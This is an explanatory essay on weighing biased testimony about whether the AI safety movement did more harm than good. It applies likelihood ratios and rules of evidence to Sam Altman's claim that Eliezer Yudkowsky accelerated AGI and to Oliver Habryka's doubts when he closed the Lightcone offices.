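# How far to trust interested witnesses who say AI safety work has done more harm than good

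## What the verdict claims and what one interested witness can add

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, campaigners and online forums that has worked since about 2000 to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Some members do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Others draft policy, give out grants or try to persuade the public. Most worry chiefly about existential risk, the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future away from humans.

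For about a decade the movement mostly courted elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants for this purpose, and that people who came up through them found jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigners now also seek a mass audience; the advocacy group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Anyone adding up what the movement has done therefore has to track where its money and alumni went, across many institutions, including the companies whose products it worries about.

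Its members also disagree about what they want. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a discussion on the forum of effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and a source of many AI safety recruits), one participant reported a poll of 39 voters. Of these, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Another 26% wanted some kind of pause now, 21% a pause if AI crosses some threshold, 31% other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed AI up inside a safe American lab. Thirty-nine forum users can't represent a movement, but the range of their answers makes it hard to defend any single verdict on "AI safety", because a criticism such as helping to start AI companies doesn't describe the people who never wanted the technology.

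The net-negative verdict is that the world is worse off than it would have been without the AI safety movement, or without some named part of it. Heads of the AI companies that the movement wants governments to regulate or slow down have reached this verdict. So have former insiders, who may need to make sense of years they now regret, and rival campaigners, who want the same donors, recruits and headlines for other causes. Political opponents have reached it too, including Matthew Petti in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. The blogger henryaj raises a milder version in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, asking whether being right about AI led effective altruists to help build the thing they were trying to control.

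Most people who say AI safety work has done more harm than good are interested witnesses, because they gain or lose money, standing, allies or self-respect according to what others believe about the question. Most of the movement's defenders are interested witnesses too, since their salaries and life's work depend on the opposite answer.

### Four claims in one sentence

Petti's version will do as a specimen. The charge is that fear of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is driving decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated", and thereby less safe. A reader who accepts that has accepted four separate things:

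1. A historical fact about who did what. Particular people in companies or in government took particular decisions: to keep a model closed, say, or to back a rule that only large firms can afford to obey.
2. A causal claim. Fear of superintelligence moved them to do it, as opposed to commercial secrecy or ordinary politics.
3. A counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if the movement, or one of its actions, had not existed. Without it, AI would today be more open and in more hands.
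4. A value judgment. Open AI in many hands is better than closed AI in few.

The causal claim is easy to confuse with the counterfactual one. Suppose a safety argument persuades an executive to keep a model closed, when the company's lawyers would have done so a month later. The safety argument caused the decision, but the world would look almost the same without it.

A commenter in another forum thread, *The AI people have been right a lot*, makes this point. Companies would have had reason to fund interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, even without a safety movement, because customers don't want a black box. The Australian government might have moved towards an AI safety institute anyway, since its statements mostly stress deepfake pornography and jobs. The commenter thinks there is a good case, from the outside, that AI would have developed much the same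 regardless. This argument weakens the net-negative verdict as much as it weakens the movement's claims to credit, because a movement that changed little can't have done much harm. Critics who call the movement both futile and ruinous have to specify which parts of its work had little effect and which did harm.

The value judgment can determine whether the same facts count as harm or benefit. Two people could agree that the movement made powerful AI arrive sooner, down to every name and date. If one expects AI to be mostly a blessing and the other expects extinction, the first would call this the best thing the movement ever did, though by accident, and the second would call it the worst. A verdict of net harm also depends on the total of all the effects. People inside the field have listed ways in which safety work could do harm, and a witness who has watched one of those harms up close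 has not necessarily seen the total.

Testimony supports some parts of the verdict better than others. A former grant-maker knows who got the money and what people said in the meeting, and may have a fair idea of why a colleague took a job, though motives are harder to see than events. But nobody has seen what would have happened without the grant. A witness can also report their own values, but that gives a reader no particular reason to share them.

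US federal courts draw a line in much the same place. Under Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness who is not an expert may offer an opinion only if it is "rationally based on the witness's perception", among other conditions. Rule 702 lets experts go beyond what they perceived if they apply reliable methods to sufficient facts. But no profession has a track record of estimating how AI would have developed if history had gone differently, because nobody can observe that alternative history to check the estimates.

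### How far one statement should move a reader

The usual measure of what a statement is worth is the likelihood ratio: how much likelier someone is to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the statement is no evidence either way. To use it, a reader turns a probability into odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiplies:

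new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

*Legal idioms*, a paper on how to reason about evidence in court, applies this to a real robbery case in which a minicab driver picked a suspect out of an identity parade. Suppose 99 other young men in the area could have committed the robbery, so that the chance of the suspect's guilt starts at 1 in 100. Suppose also that the driver would pick the suspect 90% of the time if the suspect were guilty and 10% of the time if he were innocent. The ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, and the probability of guilt rises from 1% to about 8%, a large increase but still far too low to convict.

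The same calculation can be done for a net-negative verdict. Nobody has measured the numbers used here, which only illustrate how the calculation works. Suppose a reader starts out 40% confident in the verdict, which is odds of 0.67, and a witness would come to believe it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. That makes the witness somewhat more reliable than a coin flip, which seems about right, or even generous, for a judgment that rests on a counterfactual.

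A fully honest witness gives the verdict whenever they believe it and never otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. This raises the odds from 0.67 to 1, and the probability from 40% to 50%.

Suppose, by contrast, that a partisan gives the verdict 90% of the time when believing it and, because it helps the cause, 60% of the time when not. If the verdict is true, the chance of hearing it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If it is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The ratio is 0.78 / 0.72, or about 1.08, which moves a reader from 40% to about 42%. If the witness would give the verdict regardless of belief, the ratio is exactly 1 and the reader stays at 40%.

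By comparison, a witness to a plain historical fact, such as who attended a meeting, has beliefs that track the truth much better. This witness has a 90% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false, the same as the minicab driver.

| Witness | Chance of believing it if true / if false | Chance of saying it when believing / when not | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
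|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on the verdict | 60% / 40% | 100% / 0% | 1.50 | 50% |
| Partisan, on the verdict | 60% / 40% | 90% / 60% | 1.08 | 42% |
| Says it regardless | any | equal | 1.00 | 40% |
| Honest, on a historical fact | 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 9.00 | 86% |
| Partisan, on a historical fact | 90% / 10% | 90% / 60% | 1.38 | 48% |

A partisan who saw the events is nearly as reliable as a perfectly honest person guessing what would have happened otherwise. This is a reason to read even hostile testimony closely for its names, dates and documents, and to skim its conclusions.

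Whatever numbers one picks, sincerity cannot make testimony worth more than the witness's competence to judge the question allows. Let p and q be the chances that the witness believes the claim if it is true and if it is false, and let a and b be the chances that the witness says it when believing it and when not. The ratio is then (pa + (1 − p)b) / (qa + (1 − q)b). If the witness is perfectly sincere, b = 0 and the ratio is p / q. As long as p is larger than q, any insincerity lowers the ratio towards 1. Witnesses have little competence to judge the net-negative verdict, so even sincere testimony for it adds little. On these numbers, whether a lab head is sincere makes a difference of eight percentage points.

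Motive also affects what witnesses believe before they testify. *Legal idioms* borrows a division of reliability into three parts: how well the witness could observe, how objectively the witness formed a belief, and whether the witness is telling the truth about that belief. Biased belief is probably a more common problem than lying, though arguments over interested witnesses tend to focus on lying. Someone whose job fits better with the view that safety work did harm might come to believe it 80% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false. Even if that person is wholly sincere, their testimony has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8 / 0.7, about 1.14. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it, distorts belief in a similar way even without a motive.

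Readers should get numbers like 90% and 60% mostly by comparing the witness with other people, and there is usually more than one sensible comparison. A lab head who criticises safety groups is a businessperson talking about people who want to regulate the business, but may also have made accurate public statements about AI for years. Those two comparisons give different discounts, and the evidence may not settle which one to use.

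What witnesses say also changes how reliable they look. In a second version of the minicab case, *Legal idioms* gives the driver an 80% chance of being reliable and has an unreliable driver answer at random. After the driver picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to 8% as before, but the chance that the driver is reliable falls from 80% to 7%. The suspect had only a 1% chance of being guilty to begin with, so the identification is more likely to be a random answer than a reliable one. If the model is rerun with a 40% starting chance of guilt, the chance that the driver is reliable falls only to 76%. So two readers with different starting beliefs about safety work can hear the same claim from the same critic, and one may correctly conclude that safety work may have backfired while the other correctly concludes that the critic is probably unreliable.

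That second reader should still listen. McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that testimony can substantially confirm what it asserts even when the witness's credibility drops. The driver's testimony, for example, made guilt eight times as likely even though the driver looked like a terrible witness. Independent witnesses who agree can also restore some of one another's credibility.

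### Why a motive refutes nothing

Logic textbooks name two fallacies that put too much weight on motive. The circumstantial ad hominem concludes that a position is wrong because it serves the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an industrialist whose studies find that the factory's pollution is within the law. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving even though the studies may be sound. The genetic fallacy is broader. A McGraw Hill glossary defines it as rejecting a claim because of where it came from, such as dismissing a story because the AI companies started it.

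Neither label makes it a mistake to consider motive, and Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* covers legitimate uses of such arguments as well as fallacious ones. Whether motive matters depends on what the speaker offers. If a lab head says "I was there, and safety people did more harm than good", the only evidence is the lab head's word, so it makes sense to ask how reliable the lab head is. If the same lab head publishes grant records and argues from them that safety money paid for capabilities research (work on making AI systems more able), the reader can check the records and judge the argument without relying on the lab head's word. The lab head may have left out inconvenient records, but looking for those records would help more than investigating the lab head's finances further.

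A reader who discounts a witness to nothing should return to the starting belief, 40% in the running example, and not go below it. *Legal idioms* includes a small experiment on this. The robbery suspect's grandmother gave him an alibi, and 44 people acting as jurors then learned that the alibi was bad. When they learned only that she had muddled the dates, their belief in the suspect's guilt returned to where it had been before she spoke. When a train ticket suggested that she had lied, their belief rose above that level. That increase is justified only if she knows, or at least suspects, whether her grandson did it, and is more likely to lie if he did. If she has no idea, her lie shows that she loves him but isn't evidence that he did it.

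Most critics of AI safety don't know whether the movement did more harm than good, because nobody knows how history would have gone without it. A critic's exposed motive would be evidence that the movement did good only if the critic did know and were more likely to speak up when their verdict of harm was false.

The same goes for the defenders, and the two sides accuse each other of bad motives. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes critics who accuse safety advocates of running a bought-and-paid-for influence campaign, and replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation for impure reasons of their own. Johnston grants that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. If both accusations are entirely right, the reader should discount both sets of witnesses but is no closer to knowing whether safety work did harm.

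Timing can shrink the discount. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists the motives that cynics attribute to AI company leaders who warn about AI: hyping the product, distracting from present-day harms, and getting rules written that only big companies can meet. One of his replies is that the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies, in many cases before they worked in the industry at all. An interest can't have produced a statement made before the interest existed. This rules out only that one motive, and early believers may have had others, such as standing among their friends. But the test is fair, and it should apply to critics too. A net-negative verdict is worth more if the critic wrote it down before launching a rival campaign or an AI company than if it first appeared at the launch.

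### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement that runs against the speaker's motive is better evidence than one that predates it. US courts generally refuse to hear hearsay, which is a statement that somebody made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) makes an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker is unavailable to testify. A reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made such a statement "only if the person believed it to be true", because it so damaged the speaker's property or finances, weakened the speaker's own legal claims, or risked a lawsuit or prosecution. In criminal cases, a statement that risks prosecution also needs corroboration. The drafting committee reasoned, in notes included in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), that people don't say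 things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to be satisfied that those things are true.

The idea also works outside court, without the technicalities. A safety researcher whose job and friendships depend on the movement might therefore call its work net-negative only half the time when believing it and 2% of the time when not. With the same modest competence as before, the researcher is 0.308 / 0.212, or about 1.45, times as likely to give that verdict if it is true as if it is false. A reader who thought the verdict 40% likely to be true would then think it 49% likely, nearly as large a change as the fully honest witness could produce.

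Concessions from the other direction carry weight for the same reason. The partisan in the table declines to pass the verdict 10% of the time when believing it and 40% of the time when not. If somebody asks and the partisan declines, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 / 0.28, or about 0.79, and the reader should lower their probability that the verdict is true from 40% to 34%. That six-point change is three times the size of the two-point change when the same partisan passed the verdict.

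Under the rule, however, a witness's losing something by making a statement is evidence only that the witness believed it. People sometimes ruin themselves by confessing to things that turn out to be false. The unhappy researcher's 1.45 is still under the ceiling of 1.5, and would stay under it however much the researcher had lost by making the statement.

A statement can also harm the speaker in one way and benefit them in another. The drafting committee gives the example of a prisoner who admits guilt and names an accomplice, perhaps to "curry favor with the authorities". The US Supreme Court considered such a case in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), on FindLaw. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted to carrying the drugs and told agents that they belonged to a man named Williamson. He also told them a story about a delivery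 to a dumpster, which he soon admitted was a lie. The Court held that the exception covers only those remarks that incriminate the speaker individually, because the incriminating parts of a confession don't make the rest more credible. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice O'Connor wrote, and truth that incriminates the speaker is especially persuasive. Four justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said, since even his admissions helped to portray someone else as the major offender.

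A disillusioned insider's essay should be judged the same way, sentence by sentence. "I spent eight years on this and I think I wasted them" is hard to write. "The people who ran it were reckless" is much easier to write, and may come as a relief, so the candour of the first sentence shouldn't make readers more willing to believe the second.

Insiders also tend to lose reputation, the kind of loss that lawmakers trusted least as a sign of reliability. The version of the rule that the Supreme Court sent to Congress would have covered statements that expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", and the drafters thought that motive as strong as a financial one. A House committee removed the phrase because it thought such statements lacked sufficient guarantees of reliability. The Senate committee accepted the change, but noted considerable support for the other view and three states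 that had kept such language. The House committee's doubt seems justified for AI safety. A person who publicly breaks with the movement loses some friends and may gain readers, interview requests, new allies and possibly a new employer, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the person has lost more than they gained.

The audience is often the best clue to whether a witness believes what they are saying. The committee observed that words which might curry favour when spoken in custody would easily qualify as against interest when spoken to an acquaintance. Likewise, doubts that a researcher writes in a memo to colleagues, who can only be annoyed by them, are better evidence of belief than the same doubts in an interview with a magazine that already agrees.

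## Sam Altman's claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky sped up AI

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's head, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". Yudkowsky had by then spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could, and probably would, kill everyone. According to TIME (2023), he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and the forum LessWrong in 2009.

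Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had drawn Altman and many others to the subject, had helped DeepMind raise money when few respectable people would discuss AGI, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), an item in the newsletter Smoking Robot, reproduces these reasons in full. People who claim that the AI safety movement made powerful AI arrive sooner often point to Altman's post.

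### Why Altman could mean it as praise

Later that month Altman published a statement of OpenAI's plans. The forum copy, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was AGI soon with a slow takeoff.

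The argument is that computing power grows whether or not anyone uses it for AI. If developers hold off for ten years and then find the right method, they can immediately run it on ten years' worth of extra hardware (a "compute overhang"), and AI might advance suddenly, before anyone has adapted. If they start early, each advance has to wait for the hardware, so progress comes in smaller steps and safety researchers get to study each one. Altman also thought that an early start made coordination easier. Sympathetic outsiders explained this by pointing out that in 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all of them Western, and most of them took the risk seriously.

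On this view, whoever brought AGI closer helped the world. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. That account is second-hand, and a joke or a hedge may have been lost in the retelling, but it fits much better with Altman praising Yudkowsky than blaming him.

The argument is flawed because AGI that came late with a slow takeoff would be safer still. An early start helps only if it causes the slow takeoff, and the speed of takeoff may depend mostly on the technology. A commenter on the forum copy suspected that Altman had rationalised something he wanted to do anyway, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination harder. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want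 once climate change starts to be a real threat. But the post is a compliment even if Altman's reasoning was poor or self-interested, because the argument was his stated view in the month he wrote the post.

Readers who expect AI to kill everyone took Altman's words as an accusation. Weeks later, Smoking Robot wrote that Altman had credited Yudkowsky with helping to create the move towards AGI, which Yudkowsky seemed to want nothing to do with. Members of the effective altruism forum have argued that if their movement has been bad for the world, the reason is its effect on AI timelines. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* instead used Altman's words as a reason to listen to Yudkowsky's warnings, since he had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

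So people repeated the causal claim unchanged but added their own value judgments. Altman is only one witness that Yudkowsky sped up AI, and his claim doesn't show that this did harm. Not everyone in the movement says it did, either. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), by a safety researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, judged OpenAI a net-positive influence on existential risk. The main reason was that its products were useful enough, and fallible enough, to get the public talking about AI in concrete terms.

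### What Altman gained and what he knew

Altman had an obvious reason to embarrass Yudkowsky, who has written that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Altman's reply that Yudkowsky helped to start the company is an effective put-down whether or not it's true.

Altman may also have had a subtler motive, the wish to share responsibility. *AI 16*, an edition of an AI news round-up, quotes him as losing the most sleep over the idea that OpenAI may "already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". *AI 16* suggests that founding OpenAI was the likelier mistake. If it was, Altman might take some comfort in having been inspired by Yudkowsky, the person best known for worrying about AI. But this motive is hard to reconcile with his praise for Yudkowsky, because someone who is sure that early AGI is safest has no guilt to share. Altman may have felt some approval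 and some guilt.

Altman also gave up a little credit in the post, which founders don't usually do when they explain why they founded something. That makes the part about OpenAI slightly more believable than the rest.

It's also the part Altman was best placed to know about. He was there when OpenAI began and can report his own reasons and, somewhat less reliably, those of his co-founders. On 5 December 2022, two months before the post, Yudkowsky tweeted that as far as he could remember the two had never met. If his memory is right, any influence must have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people.

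Altman was an outsider to DeepMind, the London AI lab that now belongs to Google, and was presumably repeating what he had heard about it. Nobody can know that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" to speed up AI. The comparison would have to include Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, and the Google researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It would also have to include Altman himself, who had just released ChatGPT to the public.

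The claim about OpenAI's founding has some support that doesn't depend on the 2023 post. NonZero Newsletter points out that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post ten months before OpenAI existed, when he had much less reason to fake concern. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a forum page that reprints that post and its sequel, ranks them among the clearest statements of the danger by anyone at an AGI company. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) also treats worry about rogue AI as part of OpenAI from the beginning. A writer on Astral Codex Ten who was "in the AI risk scene" at the time recalls that people there were considering founding such a lab, among other options, although the most careful thinkers were against it. The founders' leaked emails also show that they expected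 a race to AGI and decided to join it and try to steer it.

All of this makes it likely that the movement's ideas helped start OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's own influence, since by 2015 Altman could have picked up those ideas from many other people.

The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* (2026), between two of OpenAI's founders, has made more of Altman's private writing public. One exhibit, which Willison quotes, is an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He wrote that an OpenAI strategy should discourage rivals from releasing similarly powerful models and make it hard for newcomers to raise money. The email suggests that four months before the post, Altman was thinking about AI as a businessman with rivals and believed a new lab's survival could depend on finding funders. If he was right about that, helping a lab get funded matters. The email is not evidence of why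 OpenAI began.

### Who paid for the three labs

The movement's help probably mattered most to DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis pitched many investors, and nearly all of them said no to a company without a product. "Finding initial funding for this was very hard," he recalled.

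The exception was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. In a weaker version on LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with Thiel's money, and Hassabis met Thiel there. Business Insider, following The New York Times, reports that they met at a party in Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to a meeting the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The accounts are compatible if the party was held alongside the conference.

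Hassabis said, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," which can support either side. A founder who spent a year planning how to charm one billionaire might well have reached him some other way, especially since the billionaire was already paying for AI conferences. But a founder with many willing investors wouldn't spend a year preparing to meet one of them.

Other investors followed. LittleSis lists among DeepMind's owners Elon Musk, the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister, the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a major funder of AI safety work. It gives the price Google paid in January 2014 as more than $400 million. People tend to overstate Tallinn's part. When a forum user wrote that Tallinn and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn replied that his fund had skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%.

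The movement's clearest financial contribution to OpenAI was a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist causes. It came in 2017, more than a year after OpenAI opened, so it can't have caused the founding. But it would have covered nearly a year of OpenAI's spending. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses, so the total must have been about $32 million. The writer on Astral Codex Ten also remembers OpenAI asking AI risk charities for donations early on, when expecting a profit from AI seemed "kind of crazy".

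This grant is a good reason for critics to say which part of the movement they are accusing. A commenter on the LessWrong retrospective *What Just Happened* argues that Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI did significant damage, but that the attempt by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to solve alignment did not.

Anthropic drew on the movement most heavily. According to *Empire of AI*, its founders left OpenAI because they fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Early investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was not a movement figure. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then effective altruism's most famous donor, invested $500 million. But Anthropic's founders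 were already building frontier models at OpenAI, and most would presumably have kept doing so somewhere. The money created another competitor, and it may have changed who led the field more than how fast the field moved.

### From helping to found to making it happen sooner

The record supports "helped to found" for all three companies. "Made it happen sooner" is a separate claim, because a person's contribution is a poor guide to what would have happened without them. Suppose DeepMind would have failed without any one of Hassabis's drive, Thiel's cheque and Yudkowsky's introduction. Then each of the three made the whole difference, and adding up their effects counts DeepMind three times. If a second investor was waiting, Thiel and Yudkowsky made almost no difference, even though they did the same things.

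Nobody can measure how much later AI would have developed without the introduction, but made-up numbers show what the answer depends on. Someone inclined to agree with Altman might say that without it DeepMind had a 50% chance of never getting going, which would have delayed AI by two years, and a 50% chance of starting late, which would have delayed it by six months. The expected delay is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 years. A sceptic might say there was a 10% chance of failure, with a delay of one year, and a 90% chance of a late start, with a delay of about a tenth of a year. That gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 years, or a little over two months.

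OpenAI could add to either figure. It was founded partly as an answer to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, and Anthropic came out of OpenAI, so a single introduction in 2010 might have led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is the best case for Altman's claim, but each link adds doubt. If each of three links had a 50% chance of being indispensable, the chance that all three were would be one in eight.

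The other things AI progress needed were arriving anyway. The 2012 image-recognition system came from the University of Toronto and the transformer from Google, and neither owed much to people who worried about extinction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on OpenAI's website in 2026 that growing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. If so, the date of AGI depends a good deal on chip factories, which would have kept improving without Yudkowsky. But Pachocki also says that OpenAI took this lesson seriously around 2017 and sought much more computing power than it had planned to use. Someone had to decide to pay for very large models, and without OpenAI it might have been a while before a company was willing to do so.

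People arguing about this on forums sometimes assume that AI would have arrived five years later without Yudkowsky. That seems high, though not absurd. A delay of a few months to perhaps three years is easier to defend, and a decade would require some explanation of why Google, Microsoft and Facebook all failed to act. They also ask who would have got there first, which the length of the delay can't settle. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think that without him AGI would have come from finance or a less careful technology company, and that losing a few years was worth it to have leaders who at least knew about the danger.

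### Five retellings and two roots

An admission from Yudkowsky could settle part of this, since it would be a statement against interest. One forum commenter claims he has admitted that he mainly got lots of people interested in AI, helped OpenAI and DeepMind into existence, and made things dramatically worse by his own standards. The comment gives no quotation or link, and no such statement by Yudkowsky has turned up. A second user vaguely remembered something similar, but could offer only the gist of a tweet that blamed Musk. The items in the supposed admission, which are the interest in AI, DeepMind and OpenAI, are also the ones in Altman's post. Most likely, somebody remembered Altman's list and attributed it to Yudkowsky.

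In the statements he certainly made, Yudkowsky blames other people. His remark about trashing humanity's chances was about those who launched OpenAI, and he added that nothing else in their lives mattered by comparison. Some readers, not Yudkowsky himself, have extended this to everyone who made AI safety popular, including him. The commenter on *What Just Happened* also recalls an interview in which he said "I did my crying in 2015", and takes this to mean that he gave up hope after OpenAI's founding. But grieving over OpenAI's founding would not mean he was admitting to having caused it.

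A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten points out that Yudkowsky's institute originally aimed to speed up the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, because he then feared that self-replicating nanomachines would destroy the world first. This shows that he once wanted to speed up AI, but not that he succeeded.

The other retellings don't add much either.

| Retelling | What it credits to Yudkowsky | Where it probably comes from |
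|---|---|---|
| Smoking Robot | Altman's whole list | Altman's post, quoted in full |
| The Spectator | A role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder; OpenAI's founding | The Thiel anecdote and Altman's post |
| Farrell | Deserving a Nobel Prize, in Altman's view | A remark by Altman, at second hand |
| LittleSis | Hosting the conference where Hassabis met Thiel | The Thiel anecdote |
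| The forum comment | An admission that he made things worse | Probably Altman's post, with the wrong speaker |

Some retellings also exaggerate the claim. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025), a review of Hagey's book, says people regard Yudkowsky as the founder of the field of artificial general intelligence, whereas TIME calls him a founder of AI alignment. A reader who saw only the review would think he had set out to build artificial general intelligence.

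These retellings go back to one post and one anecdote, and the two may not be independent, because Altman's line about DeepMind probably rests on the same story about Thiel. Five retellings add little evidence to the original. Better evidence on DeepMind would have to come from the people who were there, and one of them, Hassabis, tells it as a story about chess.

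## Oliver Habryka's doubts when he closed the Lightcone offices

Unlike Altman, who judged the AI safety movement from outside, Oliver Habryka had spent nearly a decade building it when he began to doubt that it was doing good. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. From August 2021, Lightcone also ran an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. Some 500 to 600 people used it, including guests and people who came to parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

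In late January 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told the people who worked at the Lightcone offices that the space would close in March. Pace reposted the announcement in LessWrong's *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023), and about a month later the two published their internal messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

The office served effective altruists, alignment researchers and the rationality community, which is the circle around LessWrong that tries to reason better. Habryka explained that the office only made sense if these people were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer trusted that they were. In an older list of worries that he posted with the messages, he feared that a lot of field-building (recruiting, training and housing people to work on AI risk) was "net-negative for the world", and that a lot of his own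 recent work had been bad for the world too.

One commenter summarised Habryka's doubts as a claim that the two communities "might be incredibly net negative". Habryka put it more mildly, saying only that he was worried about a lot of the work. In the closing message he also said he was glad about Lightcone's overall effect on the people around it and might well come back to building for them.

Someone could close an office over doubts much weaker than a belief that the field does net harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Habryka had once been certain that growing the field did good, and by 2023 thought it 60% likely to do good and 40% likely to do an equal amount of harm. The expected benefit would then be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of what it had been. An office that costs about $1.4 million a year might easily not be worth running for a fifth of the benefit, even to someone who still thinks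 the field is probably good.

### What he saw and what he concluded

Habryka thought the movement had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. A reader asked whether by a "quite large" effect on timelines he meant more than a decade. He seems to have answered that this was about 3% likely, because hardware would get cheap enough for somebody to try today's methods within ten years anyway.

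He also suspected that warnings about AGI had mostly made people excited about it and keen to race. He observed that people who worried about AGI had done a large share of the work towards it. He considered the alternative that the movement attracts clever people who like strange ideas and who might have advanced AI anyway, but he thought it less likely. All of this is guesswork about a world without the movement. Someone replying in the comments, evidently Pace, reported something that Lightcone's staff could see for themselves, which is that a "huge component" of what the office did was cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

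Habryka also complained that much alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research. He thought researchers had a political reason to present a project as both, since effective altruists would then respect it and the labs would still want it. He made a similar argument about RLHF, the method of training chatbots on human ratings. He believed that a "really substantial fraction" of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field "seem legit".

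That last claim got a better test than anything else in the post, because one of the people it described replied. Habryka put all of DeepMind's safety work in this category, and said he got the idea from conversations with Rohin Shah, who worked there. Shah agreed that a "non-trivial portion" of the work, especially Shah's own, aimed at legitimacy, and defended that as a good thing to do. But Shah called it "pretty wild" to put all of the work there, and listed projects on supervising AI systems, understanding how they work internally and studying how they acquire wrong goals. Habryka replied that he was talking about people's motives, not how they divided their work. Another commenter, Thomas, guessed that 10–20% of the whole field was in the "seem legit" camp. Shah had a job to defend, but Habryka had most likely noticed something real and overstated it.

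Habryka complained that effective altruists had recruited so aggressively around San Francisco that they displaced much of the rationality community, which he thought better equipped to think about alignment. Pace added that one person in the office often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in a piece of research or was trying to work out how the system handed out rewards. Another person had come to find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is another prominent alignment researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they were looking for, they admitted they didn't know much about him.

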